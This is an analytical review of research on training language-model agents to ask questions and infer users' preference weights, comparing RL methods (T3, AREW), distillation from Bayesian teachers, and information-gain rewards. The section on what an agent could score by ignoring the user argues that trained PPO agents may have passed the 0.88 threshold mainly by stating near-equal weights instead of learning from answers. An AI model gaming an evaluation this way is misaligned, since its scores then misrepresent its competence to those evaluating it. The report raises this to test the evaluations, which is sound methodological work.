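| | 50% | 44.67 |
| | 80% | 39.00 |
| Stated weights barely move, fixed threshold | 60th percentile | 44.33 |
| | 75th | 50.67 |
| | 85th | 49.00 |
| Stated weights barely move, adaptive threshold | 20th percentile | 43.67 |
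| | 40th | 44.33 |
| | 60th | 60.33 |
| | 80th | 43.67 |
| | 90th | 39.67 |

The fixed-threshold results suggest that T3 can work without the true weights, which matters for tasks where nobody knows the right answer. It is less clear that this rule detects a trap, because an agent's estimate may stop moving when the agent is lost or when it has found a good answer. At the 75th percentile, three-quarters of the averages count as stalled, so the rule probably ends most dialogues soon after it has enough turns to average. The benefit might come just from shorter dialogues. Training with a fixed, lower turn limit would test this.

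The adaptive version got the best PPO score, 60.33, at the 60th percentile, but the settings on either side scored 44.33 and 43.67. Nothing about the method explains why only the 60th percentile should work. The gap is more likely due to variation between training runs, which only repeated runs could rule out.

Stopping too early is also harmful. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues cut a random share of successful dialogues short at the third turn. The more dialogues they cut, the lower the advantages of the early questions became, because the cuts removed later progress that those questions had made possible.

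### What an agent could score by ignoring the user

As the three-film example showed, an agent can pass this test without asking any questions by making a flat guess that gives every attribute the same weight. Zou and colleagues don't report how often that would happen, so the estimates below were calculated for this report.

The cosine similarity between equal weights and a user's true weights simplifies to

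(average weight) / √(average squared weight)

If each true weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average weight is about 0.5 and the average squared weight about ⅓. The similarity is then about 0.5/0.577, or 0.87, just below the threshold of 0.88. With eight attributes, the similarity varies between users with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and it exceeds the threshold for roughly 49% of them.

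This assumes the task has eight attributes. Zou and colleagues left a placeholder for the number in their published instructions, but they adapted the task from Badola and colleagues, whose films have eight. The exact number makes little difference, since with six attributes the flat guess would pass for about 52% of users.

The distribution of the weights matters more. If the weights came from the grid that Li and colleagues describe, which stops at 0.9, the flat guess would pass for about 36% of users. Its average similarity would be 0.85. This matches the starting similarity in their episodes, which is a useful check on the method.

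With weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, an agent that ignored the user would do better than untrained Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ordinary PPO, and about as well as PPO with T3. On the grid, it would still beat Gemini and untrained Qwen by a wide margin.

Gemini may have learned something from the answers despite its low score, because cosine similarity favours cautious estimates. Weights drawn at random between 0 and 1 have an average similarity of only about 0.76 with the true ones. An agent that states large differences between the weights therefore scores much lower when some of them are wrong, while one that stays close to equal weights is fairly safe from a low score.

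Zou and colleagues also trained and tested the PPO agent at other thresholds, which allows a closer comparison:

| Similarity needed to pass | Flat guess (calculated) | PPO | PPO with T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 68% | 55.33 | 63.00 |
| 0.88 | about 49% | 42.00 | 49.00 |
| 0.90 | about 35% | 33.67 | 37.67 |
| 0.95 | about 6% | 4.33 | 3.67 |

PPO with T3 scores within about five points of the flat guess at every threshold. These scores provide no evidence that the agent learned much from its users, though they don't prove that it ignored them, since it may have passed the threshold for different users than a flat guess would. Training could have raised Qwen's score from 23.67 to 42.00 or 49.00 largely by teaching it to state more even weights.

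Results with the random stopping rule support the same conclusion. With an 80% chance of stopping on each turn, 96% of training dialogues end by the second turn, so the agent has little opportunity to learn how to combine ten answers. It still scored 39.00, only 3 points less than an agent trained on full dialogues.

The evidence is stronger for the GSPO agents, which probably did use the user's answers. Their scores of 59.00 and 62.00 are well above the 49% expected from guessing equal weights, and no other fixed guess is likely to do much better when every attribute's weight has the same distribution. Replacing the user's answers with random ones and measuring how far the score fell would test this directly.

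### Measuring improvement instead

A follow-up by Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, includes a similar test on a different task. An agent had to diagnose a patient by asking questions, but in the test the patient answered every question with "Unknown". Accuracy fell from 41.25% to 30.50% for the untrained model and from 61.00% to 55.50% for the trained one. Training made the agent more accurate and roughly halved the drop in accuracy when the patient gave no information. It also made the agent more likely to stick to its first judgment.

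The paper calls this pattern information self-locking. A model that can't interpret answers gets little reward for asking better questions, and a model that asks poor questions gets few useful answers to learn from. The main theorem bounds how fast either skill can improve in terms of the current level of both, so a model that starts out weak at both will improve slowly. This is closer to what one would expect with an accurate critic, where good questions earn too little credit instead of blame.

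An experiment by Zou and colleagues supports one half of this argument. They kept an agent's questions the same but replaced its own belief updating with a stronger method, such as a hand-written rule. The quality of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the final reward. The agent's poor updating had masked the value of its questions during training.

The follow-up also changes how it scores preference estimation. Every dialogue starts from a guess of 0.5 for each weight, and the score is the improvement in cosine similarity over that guess, scaled from 0 to 100. An agent that never updates that guess scores zero.

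| Agent | Eight attributes | Six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 2.67 | 4.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 3.14 | 5.70 |
| o4-mini | 8.42 | 12.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 30.52 | 32.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO with AREW | 47.89 | 44.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PPO | 55.21 | 6.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PPO with AREW | 61.28 | 54.65 |

The untrained models barely improved on equal weights, as the calculation above suggests. PPO usually helped a good deal once the reward depended on improvement. These scores are much better evidence than the pass rates at 0.88 that a model can learn this task by reinforcement.

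#### Crediting questions and updates separately

AREW, the paper's new method, labels individual steps as good or bad. A question is good if each film beats the other on at least one attribute, because the answer then depends on how the user weighs the attributes. A question is bad if it repeats an earlier one or if one film is at least as good on every attribute. An update is good if it brings the agent's stated weights closer to the true ones. The training program then moves credit within each dialogue from the bad steps to the good ones and leaves the final reward unchanged. Unlike T3, which discards the part of a dialogue where the agent seems lost, AREW keeps the whole dialogue.

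The largest gains came on a variant in which the agent picks three attributes each turn and the user compares two films on those alone. A dialogue succeeds if the final similarity is more than 0.03 above that of the flat guess. PPO raised Qwen's success rate only from 10.00% to 18.33%, and the trained model's stated weights moved slightly further from the true weights on an average turn. Adding AREW raised the success rate to 80.33%. When the program labelled only the questions and not the updates, the success rate was 32.00%, so most of the gain depended on helping the model interpret the answers.

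The same variant gives some idea of how much training runs can differ. To test whether AREW tolerates mistakes, Zou and colleagues reversed a random share of the labels:

| Share of labels reversed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80.3% |
| 10% | 40.0% |
| 20% | 65.0% |
| 30% | 31.3% |
| 40% | 22.3% |
| 50% | 30.3% |

More mistakes shouldn't help, so the rise from 40.0% to 65.0% probably reflects differences between runs. At 50% the labels contain no information, yet the model did 12 points better than with PPO alone. Llama's results with PPO, 55.21 with eight attributes and 6.00 with six, suggest similar instability. If runs of the original preference-estimation task vary even half as much, T3's gains of 1 to 7 points there could disappear or reverse when someone repeats the training.

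## Training a language model to imitate a Bayesian agent

In reinforcement learning, a model has to discover good questions and good updates by trial and error. On the film task, a Bayesian program already produces both, so a language model could learn by copying it instead. Li and colleagues tried this method, called distillation, with the program as the teacher and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as the student.

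### The recipe

The main teacher is the variational agent that picks questions by expected information gain. It found the best film in 41.0% of test episodes. Li and colleagues wrote a generator to make new film episodes for training in the benchmark's format. The generator produced 220 tables of films with 20 users each, or 4,400 episodes, and rejected any table or weight vector that also appears in the test set. The teacher played all the episodes in about four hours of processor time, and a script turned each one into a written dialogue. The student trained on 3,600 of these dialogues.

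The student model is trained by ordinary next-word prediction. It learns to predict the teacher's next words from the dialogue so far, but not the user's answers. Li and colleagues used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Training each student model on the film task took less than four hours on two A100 graphics processors.

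Each dialogue has two versions. In the action-only version, the teacher asks ten questions and then makes a recommendation. In the written-weights version, the teacher also writes its current estimate of the eight weights before each question. On the last turn, it writes the weights again, writes a score for each of the 40 unseen films, and recommends the one with the highest score.

One of the written-weights dialogues starts like this:

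| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights written before the first question | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Weights written after the user answers no | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

The teacher starts in the middle of the permitted range of 0 to 0.9. The answer mainly raises the seventh weight and lowers the eighth, so the two films probably differed most in those attributes. The list at the end pairs each title with its utility under the final weights. For films D and E from the earlier example and an estimate of (0.75, 0.25, 0.53), it would read "D: 0.57; E: 0.45", and the recommendation would be D.

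The written weights are the averages of the teacher's belief and leave out its uncertainty. The student therefore can't calculate a question's information gain from the weights it has written, and has to learn from examples which questions the teacher asks.

The student gets no credit for writing down accurate weights, but writing them made a large difference on the 1,000 test episodes:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Best film found | Average position of its pick among 40 films |
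|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.2% | 20.3 |
| Trained on actions only | 8.5% | 16.4 |
| Trained with written weights | 34.5% | 4.9 |
| Trained with written weights from the particle agent | 40.9% | 3.7 |

The student trained to imitate the more accurate particle agent did about as well as the variational teacher, but scored well below the particle agent's 56.2%.

On the benchmark's scale, the two students with written weights scored 90.0 and 93.1, compared with 84.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence about general ability, because the students had been trained on thousands of similar episodes. They were also given the list of candidate films from the start, and Gemini wasn't.

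Li and colleagues thought of adding the weights after seeing the action-only students fail on the test episodes, so those episodes had influenced the method. But the result also held on 200 new episodes from their generator, where the student found the best film 32.0% of the time with written weights and 10.5% without them.

### Where the action-only student fails

An action-only student might do badly because it asks poor questions or because it makes poor use of the answers. To find out which, Li and colleagues swapped out each part separately. They gave the student its teacher's ten questions and answers and asked only for a recommendation. They also took the student's own questions and answers and had a near-exact Bayesian calculation pick the film. These are the percentages of episodes in which each combination found the best film:

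| Questions | Student recommends | Bayesian calculation recommends |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 8.5% | 30.5% |
| The teacher's | 8.5% | 47.3% |

Better questions didn't help when the student made the recommendation. Using the Bayesian calculation to make the recommendation, with the student's own questions, more than tripled the success rate. For the action-only student of the particle agent, the rate rose from 7.9% to 44.8%. Most of the failure therefore occurs after the questions are asked, although the second column shows that the student's questions were also worse than the teacher's.

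Li and colleagues describe this as a read-out failure, but the Bayesian calculation replaces both inferring the weights from the answers and scoring the films, so the swap test can't show which step the student gets wrong. The student probably does both badly, since its choices seldom followed the films' attribute scores when Li and colleagues shuffled those scores among the titles.

The action-only format makes both steps unusually hard because the student can't write down intermediate results. Before writing the first word of a title, it has to infer eight weights from ten answers and then score 40 films on eight attributes, which takes 320 multiplications. Writing down the weights divides this work into smaller steps, because the student can start each update from its previous estimate and score one film at a time.

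The student learned these steps well. It recommended the top film on its own written list in 97.6% of episodes. Its final weights were on average 0.63 away from the true ones, and a near-exact calculation from the same answers would have given weights 0.59 away. Most of its remaining error about the weights therefore comes from the questions it asked.

Writing the weights also improved the student's questions. On average, they fell short of the best available question by 0.23 bits, compared with 0.40 for the action-only student. This helps explain why the student found the best film in 34.5% of episodes, while even ideal recommendations based on the action-only student's questions would have found it in only 30.5%.

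#### When writing things down helps

Results from two other puzzles in the benchmark fit this explanation. In one, the agent must work out three hidden logic circuits, whose behaviour can be described by 24 bits. It can look up 18 of them, one per turn, and must then state all 24. The action-only student got every bit right in 92.0% of episodes, and writing its beliefs raised this only to 92.7%. Most of the answer is already in the conversation, so the student has little left to compute.

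In the word-guessing puzzle, where the student has to combine the feedback from all its guesses, the written version cut the average number of attempts from 19.2 to 3.4.

The form of the notes also affects the student's accuracy. In an early version of the word puzzle, the student listed the remaining words whole. It copied the format perfectly, but its lists were nearly always wrong. Language models process text in chunks that can obscure individual letters, so the student probably couldn't check the feedback against the words. Li and colleagues fixed this by having it spell out each word letter by letter and write a verdict on each one.

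Written notes can also preserve a mistake. In about 2% of word games, the student dropped the secret word from its list and almost never put it back. The teacher's transcripts contain no such mistakes, so the student saw no examples of how to correct one. A mistake in the film weights is easier to correct than one in a word list because later answers can still change the weights, but the training doesn't teach the student to notice when its estimate is wrong.

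### Which parts of the teacher matter

Li and colleagues trained students on several teachers using the same episodes and settings. The table shows how often each student found the best film and how many different pairs it asked about in its ten turns. The last column is for the written-weights students, except in the bottom row.

| Teacher | Actions only | Written weights | Different pairs asked |
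|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, variational belief | 8.5% | 34.5% | 7.0 |
| Information gain, particle belief | 7.9% | 40.9% | 9.5 |
| Uncertainty sampling, variational belief | 6.4% | 19.4% | 4.1 |
| Random questions, variational belief | 10.5% | 17.6% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | not tested | 9.9 |

Among the students with written weights, switching the teacher from random questions to questions chosen by information gain added 16.9 percentage points, and switching the teacher from the variational belief to particles added 6.4. The teachers themselves had gained more from better inference than from better questions.

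The last column suggests why. The student of the random teacher asked about only two different pairs on average and spent the other eight turns repeating them, whereas the teacher had repeated just 2.2% of its questions. This is probably because Li and colleagues always took the student's most probable output. When the teacher picks pairs at random, the student can't predict which comes next, so it should give all 190 pairs roughly equal probability. Whichever pair is slightly more probable than the rest is then chosen turn after turn. If the student had sampled from its probabilities instead, it would probably have asked varied, random questions.

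The 16.9 points therefore reflect both the value of informative questions and how well each student copied its teacher. The same applies to uncertainty sampling, whose student repeated 59% of its questions although the teacher rarely repeated one.

The other puzzles give cleaner evidence for teaching with information gain, because the random teacher's students rarely or never repeated themselves in them. On the circuits, the action-only student of the information-gain teacher beat the random teacher's student by 42 points. In the word game, the written-notes version led by 20.5 points in games solved within three attempts.

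A teacher with more accurate inference didn't always produce a better student. On the circuits, the student of an exact Bayesian teacher got everything right in 64.3% of episodes, compared with 92.0% for the student of the variational teacher, although both teachers were perfect. When the students wrote out beliefs, the gap narrowed, with scores of 84.0% and 92.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact teacher's choices between equally good questions were harder to predict, but they didn't test this.

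#### A larger language model as teacher

The 70-billion-parameter Llama was a poor teacher on the circuits, where its student never got a whole episode right. In the film task, its student found the best film in 5.2% of episodes, compared with 8.5% for the action-only student of the Bayesian teacher. Both students did so poorly that this result is harder to interpret.

The questions asked by the 70-billion-parameter model's student don't explain its weaker results. When the Bayesian calculation made the recommendation, that student reached 33.0%, slightly more than the 30.5% for the Bayesian teacher's student, which repeated half its questions. Li and colleagues didn't have the larger model write out weights, because that model has no explicit belief to copy. The film results therefore don't show how much of the successful students' advantage came from having a Bayesian teacher and how much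 from writing down the intermediate steps.

#### Repeated questions and the limits of one run

Even the student with written weights from the main teacher wasted about 30% of its turns on repeated questions, compared with 6.4% for the teacher. Blocking repeats would have prevented this, but Li and colleagues chose not to filter or repair the student's output.

Each student had only one training run. In the word game, two teachers produced identical training dialogues, so comparing their students gives some idea of how much results might vary between runs. These students needed 3.4 and 3.1 attempts with written notes, but 19.2 and 15.4 without them. The 26-point gain from written weights on films is too large to dismiss as such variation. The 6.4-point gain from better inference is less certain, and the differences between the action-only film students are too small to interpret.

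The simulated user also never makes a mistake in training or testing. Nobody has tested how these students would respond to a user whose answers conflict.

### Learning from a Bayesian model's guesses

An earlier project applied the same idea to a simpler task, in which the assistant learns from a user's choices without asking questions. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who book flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one. The user then reveals which flight they preferred.

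The users follow the linear model, but their weights can be negative. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences. After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights. Random picks would be right 33% of the time. An exact Bayesian assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

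Untrained language models improved much less. Three small models hardly changed over the five rounds. Among the larger ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved most, from 45% to 58%. Extending the dialogue to 30 rounds or asking the models to reason step by step did not help meaningfully. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

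Qiu and colleagues then trained the three small models in two ways. One set of dialogues showed an assistant that always recommended the flight the user preferred. The other showed the Bayesian assistant's best guesses, which were often wrong in the early rounds. These are the accuracies after the first and fifth rounds:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
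|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

A language model learns better from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, even when they are wrong, than from correct answers. Early in a dialogue, the correct answer depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, so a model trained on correct answers has to predict things it can't know. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on choices the model has also seen, so the model has a consistent rule to learn. This advantage may shrink as the training set grows, because the unpredictable part of the correct answers should average out over enough dialogues. Qiu and colleagues used 6,240 dialogues, ten for each possible user.

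#### Beliefs inside the trained models

A later study, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), examined what the two kinds of training had changed inside the model. It used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to decode what the Gemma models had inferred about the user's weights. An ordinary program then computed each flight's expected utility from the decoded belief and picked the best flight.

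| Training | Model's own choice matches the Bayesian assistant | Program's choice from the decoded belief matches |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 69% | 78% |

For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, the program's choices were barely better than the model's own, so the model's remaining errors seem to come mostly from its belief about the user rather than from turning that belief into a recommendation. The model trained on correct answers has a less accurate belief and also fails to use some of the information it has. The probes are imperfect, so some of the apparent error in the beliefs may come from the decoding.

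Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the models use these beliefs to make recommendations. They altered each model's internal activity to represent a particular preference, then measured whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%, where chance is 50%.

The flight models learned to make good recommendations without writing down any weights, but the student models trained only on actions in the film task did not. The film task is much harder to do without written weights because it has 100 million possible users instead of 624, and 40 candidate films instead of three flights. The flight models also trained on far more example recommendations, about 31,000 compared with 3,600 for the film models.

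Qiu and colleagues asked a model to rate a user's flight preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then had a program choose a flight from those ratings. The program's choices were generally better than the model's own recommendations.

### Carrying the skill to other tasks

On the film task, the student has no practical advantage over its teacher. The Bayesian program is more accurate and finishes an episode in about three seconds on a CPU, while the student with written weights takes two minutes on a GPU. Distillation becomes useful if the student can apply what it learned to tasks for which nobody can write such a program, for instance because the options are described in free text. The two projects reached opposite conclusions about whether it can.

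Qiu and colleagues found that the skill carried over to other products. They tested the models trained on flights on hotels, described by distance, price, rating and amenities. Training on Bayesian guesses about flights raised accuracy on hotels by 23 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. In a simulated online shop with descriptions of real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in a certain size, accuracy rose by 11 to 26 points, although models trained directly on shopping did better. Training on correct answers also helped in both settings, but less.

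Li and colleagues trained students on two of their three puzzles, tested them on the third, and found almost no transfer. All three puzzles used the same answer format so that formatting errors would not determine the result.

| Puzzle left out of training | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on this puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Best film found | 2.2% | 2.8% | 34.5% |
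| Words | Average attempts | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |
| Circuits | Questions revealed enough to identify the circuits | 46% | 5% | 99.7% |

The students learned the two puzzles they trained on, but the training hurt performance on the circuits, where the student repeated 39% of its questions.

A separate experiment tested whether students had at least learned to recognize an informative question. Li and colleagues trained them to rank eight possible questions by expected information gain on two puzzles, then tested them on the third. Each puzzle was held out in turn, and no student beat both the untrained model and a control trained on scrambled rankings. On the circuits, the student favoured inputs containing many ones, whether or not they were informative. The film test couldn't have shown much, because even the student trained on films ranked film questions little better than chance.

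#### Two explanations for the difference

One possible explanation is that choosing questions is harder to transfer to new tasks than updating beliefs. A good question depends on the form of the puzzle, so learning which two films to compare doesn't help in choosing which word to guess. Qiu and colleagues' models are only shown what users choose, so they need to learn only updating.

The other explanation is how much the new task differs from the training task. Recommending hotels is nearly the same problem as recommending flights, with different attribute names. Online shopping differs more, but the model still picks from a list, learns the user's choice and tries again. Li and colleagues' puzzles have different hidden quantities, questions, feedback and final answers, so a student that has learned to write eight weights and 40 film scores has no procedure for stating 24 bits.

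The two projects differ in both respects, so comparing them can't resolve the question. Work on training models to ask questions in ordinary language provides some further evidence.

### Rewarding informative questions

Several groups in 2026 used expected information gain as a reward in reinforcement learning, so the model learns to ask informative questions without copying a teacher's transcripts. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models to play 20 Questions. The training program uses the BED-LLM method to calculate each question's information gain from the model's own hypotheses, and adds a reward for naming the right answer soon afterwards.

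The models were trained on 1,000 things to guess from 20 categories, then tested on two other categories, animals and plants. The smaller model's success rate rose from 7.6% to 21.0% on animals and from 6.8% to 16.6% on plants. The 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. After training, the smaller model also made specific guesses earlier in the game. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test the two rewards separately, so some of the smaller model's improvement may come from guessing sooner instead of asking better questions.

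The trained models played at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM because they don't need this calculation after training. But the gains barely transferred to MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) made two changes in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. Their model writes out its reasoning before each question, and the reward applies to both the reasoning and the question. GPT-5, a stronger model, estimates the probability of each answer, so the reward doesn't depend on the trained model's own estimates.

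They trained a small Gemma model on animals and tested it on animals, plants, celebrities and countries. The version trained to reason before asking questions had the best success rate in all four categories. The version trained to ask questions without reasoning first beat the untrained model on animals, celebrities and countries but did worse on plants. Turning on reasoning in the untrained model lowered its success rate, so the improvement came from the training. As with the film students, writing out the intermediate steps seems to be part of what the model has to learn.

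For the medical test, Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on 20 Questions games about diseases. The model asked each simulated patient five questions, and GPT-5 made a diagnosis from the answers. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 cases of skin diseases that were not in the training set, and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other branches of medicine. GPT-5 also gave the correct diagnosis a higher probability on average. The accuracy gains are encouraging, but they amount to four and five extra correct diagnoses, which is too few to be conclusive.

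#### Who judges the question

A reward for informative questions needs a model of what the answer would reveal. If the model being trained is used for this, its misconceptions affect the reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) warns that the reward can also drift as the model changes during training. The paper instead uses a frozen reference model and rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises that model's confidence in the correct final answer.

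An outside judge can also be wrong. Kriz and colleagues trained one model with a reward computed as if every animal were a mammal, so asking "Is it a mammal?" earned nothing. That model did badly on other animals, as expected, but it also did worse on unseen mammals than a model trained on animals of all kinds. This suggests that varied training helps even on narrow tasks.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) adds to the reward for each question an estimate of how well the conversation will end if it continues from there, so that questions that help only later also get credit.

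#### Weighing the explanations

In 20 Questions, models trained on some categories got better at asking about others, which is evidence that question-asking skill can transfer. But these tasks are similar to the training task, and the gains on medical questioning were much smaller or less certain. Overall, the results suggest that the skill transfers to similar tasks but transfers little to very different ones.

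The range of training tasks probably matters as well. Hartmann and colleagues used 20 categories, while Li and colleagues trained their student models on only two puzzles. With so few, a model can learn a separate procedure for each puzzle without having to learn what makes a question informative in general.

None of the question-asking projects ran the experiment most relevant to preference elicitation, which is to test transfer between two tasks in which a user has hidden weights. Li and colleagues could, for example, give the student model they trained on films a table of hotels or laptops with different attributes and let it ask its ten pairwise questions. Qiu and colleagues achieved this kind of transfer, but here the model would choose the questions, so the experiment would directly distinguish between the two explanations.

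## From inferred weights to unseen options

Researchers use "generalization" to describe several things. An agent that has learned a user's weights may face a new task, new options, a different spread of attribute scores or a new user.

| What changes | Example | Do correct weights still work? |
|---|---|---|
| The options | Films the agent hasn't asked about | Yes |
| The spread of attribute scores | Soundtrack scores that barely vary among the seen films but vary widely among the unseen ones | Yes |
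| The user | Another viewer choosing from the same films | No |
| The attributes | A price for each film, or hotels instead of films | Only for attributes that stay the same |

Correct weights still work after the first two changes because the linear formula gives a utility for any list of scores. A new film can therefore differ from the old ones and combine scores in a way that no question did. This requires the user's utility to be linear over the whole range of scores. If a user's liking for dialogue levels off at high scores, weights learned from films with little dialogue will overrate films full of it.

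In practice the agent has only estimated weights, and with these, the second change is riskier than the first. In the running example, answers about films A, B and C can't distinguish the true weights, (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), from (0.6, 0, 0.3), where each weight is 0.2 lower, because each film's scores add up to the same total. Suppose two unseen films have larger, unequal totals. P scores (0.7, 0.3, 0.6) and R scores (0.6, 0.9, 0.6). The user prefers R, by 0.96 to 0.92, but the lower weights put P ahead, by 0.60 to 0.54. Badola and colleagues build a change of spread into their benchmark by giving the seen films simpler scores than the unseen ones.

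Each user has their own weights, so a new user needs new questions. The form of the model, the method of asking and updating, and a prior based on earlier users can all carry over. The test users in the film experiments are new, but they come from the same population as the training users. The approach could work less well for a different population. For example, the variational belief that Li and colleagues use restricts every weight to between 0 and 0.9. If a user disliked dialogue, its estimated weight could approach zero but never become negative, however many answers showed the dislike.

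A new attribute is even harder, because the earlier answers contain no information about it. If its weight lies between 0 and 1 and the agent guesses 0.5, the guess can be wrong by up to 0.5. When two options differ by 0.4 on that attribute, that error alone can make the agent misjudge the gap between them by up to 0.2. In a different domain, every attribute is new, so the agent has only its skill at asking questions and updating its estimates. The transfer experiments with hotels and puzzles tested that skill.

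### How much a wrong weight can cost

For the first two changes, a short derivation shows how errors in the weights affect the recommendation. Let w be the true weights and ŵ the estimate. Let b be the option that is really best for the user and c the option the agent chooses. The user's loss is the difference in true utility:

loss = w · (b − c)

The agent chose c because it looked at least as good as b under the estimate, so ŵ · (b − c) is zero or negative. Subtracting it can't make the right-hand side smaller, which gives

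loss ≤ (w − ŵ) · (b − c) ≤ |w − ŵ| × |b − c|

The loss is at most the error in the weights multiplied by the difference between the best option and the chosen one. If the two options are nearly identical, even a large error causes little loss. An error also causes no loss if the two options don't differ in the direction of the error.

To see this in the example, take P again and another unseen film, Q, which scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.1). The user prefers P, by 0.92 to 0.89. All four estimates below fit the user's answers about A, B and C:

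| Estimated weights | Cosine similarity to the true weights | Estimated utility of P | Estimated utility of Q | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.987 | 0.96 | 1.03 | Q |
| (0.9, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.998 | 1.08 | 1.05 | P |
| (0.6, 0, 0.5) | 0.969 | 0.72 | 0.59 | P |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0.53) | 0.997 | 0.92 | 0.88 | P |

The first estimate looks excellent but leads to the wrong film. It overrates pace and dialogue by 0.1 each and underrates visual detail by 0.1. All three errors favour Q, which has more pace, more dialogue and less visual detail than P. The actual loss is 0.03, while the first form of the bound allows a loss of 0.10 and the second 0.11.

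The second estimate is as far from the true weights as the first, at a distance of 0.17. But each of its weights is too high by the same amount, and the scores of P and Q both total 1.6, so the errors cancel out when the two films are compared. The third estimate is farther from the true weights than either of the others and has a lower cosine similarity to them, but it still picks the right film.

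The bound also shows why a high cosine similarity can be misleading. Rescaling the estimated weights does not change any recommendation, so we can scale them to be as close as possible to the true weights w. The remaining error is |w| sin θ, where cos θ is the cosine similarity. At a similarity of 0.88, the pass mark in the preference-estimation task, this error is 47% of the length of w. It is 28% at 0.96 and 14% at 0.99.

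Small differences in similarity can go with large differences in recommendations. On the episodes that Li and colleagues generated for training, ten questions chosen by information gain raised the average similarity from 0.85 to 0.94 with the variational belief and to 0.96 with particles. The variational agent found the best film in 43% of episodes and the particle agent in 55%.

### Why the top pick tends to be overrated

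The example with P and Q involves one unlucky pair, but this kind of mistake becomes more likely with a long list of options, because the agent picks whichever option has the highest estimated utility. An option can rank first because it is good or because errors inflated its estimate, and often both are true. Even if an agent's estimates are right on average across all the options, its estimate for the one it selects will tend to be too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

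The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose all the films are equally good and the agent's errors about them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent would then overrate its top pick by about 0.06 on average with two films, and by about 0.22 with 40.

Under a linear model the errors aren't independent, because every film's estimated utility uses the same weights. The agent favours films that score high on the attributes it overrates. In the example, the first estimate overrates Q by 0.14 but P by only 0.04. A longer list is more likely to include a film whose utility these errors greatly overstate. It will usually contain better films too, but the agent should expect its pick to be less good than it looks.

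Smith and Winkler propose to correct this with Bayesian estimates, which pull extreme values back towards what the prior makes plausible. Averaging over every weight vector that fits the answers has this effect. The last row of the table uses that average, and the resulting choice is P. If the prior and the model of the user's answers are both correct, the agent's expected utility for its recommendation is right on average, however long the list is. This guarantee doesn't hold for an agent that settles on one vector merely because it fits the answers.

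Offering the user a shortlist would also help. Li and colleagues' variational agent with information gain gave the user's true favourite an average rank of 3.4 among the 40 films, and the particle agent gave it an average rank of 2.4. A list of five films would probably have included the favourite much more often than a single recommendation did, although the benchmark doesn't allow lists.

### Film recommendation after reinforcement learning

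The film-recommendation task that Zou and colleagues used tests the first kind of change, new options with familiar attributes. It is also a better test of learning than preference estimation, where an agent could pass often by guessing equal weights. In the film task, equal weights would only lead the agent to the film with the largest total score, which is the favourite of some users but not most. These are the percentages of 300 test episodes in which each agent named the user's exact favourite:

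| Agent | Without T3 | With T3 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.33 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.00 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 27.67 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO | 24.33 | 38.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO | 12.00 | 32.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GSPO | 14.67 | 55.67 |

All three models trained without T3 scored below the untrained one. The small drop for PPO could be chance, but the drops of 16 points for GRPO and 13 for GSPO are too large for the sampling of test episodes to explain. Zou and colleagues' claim that every trained agent substantially outperforms the untrained model holds for their other four tasks but not for this one.

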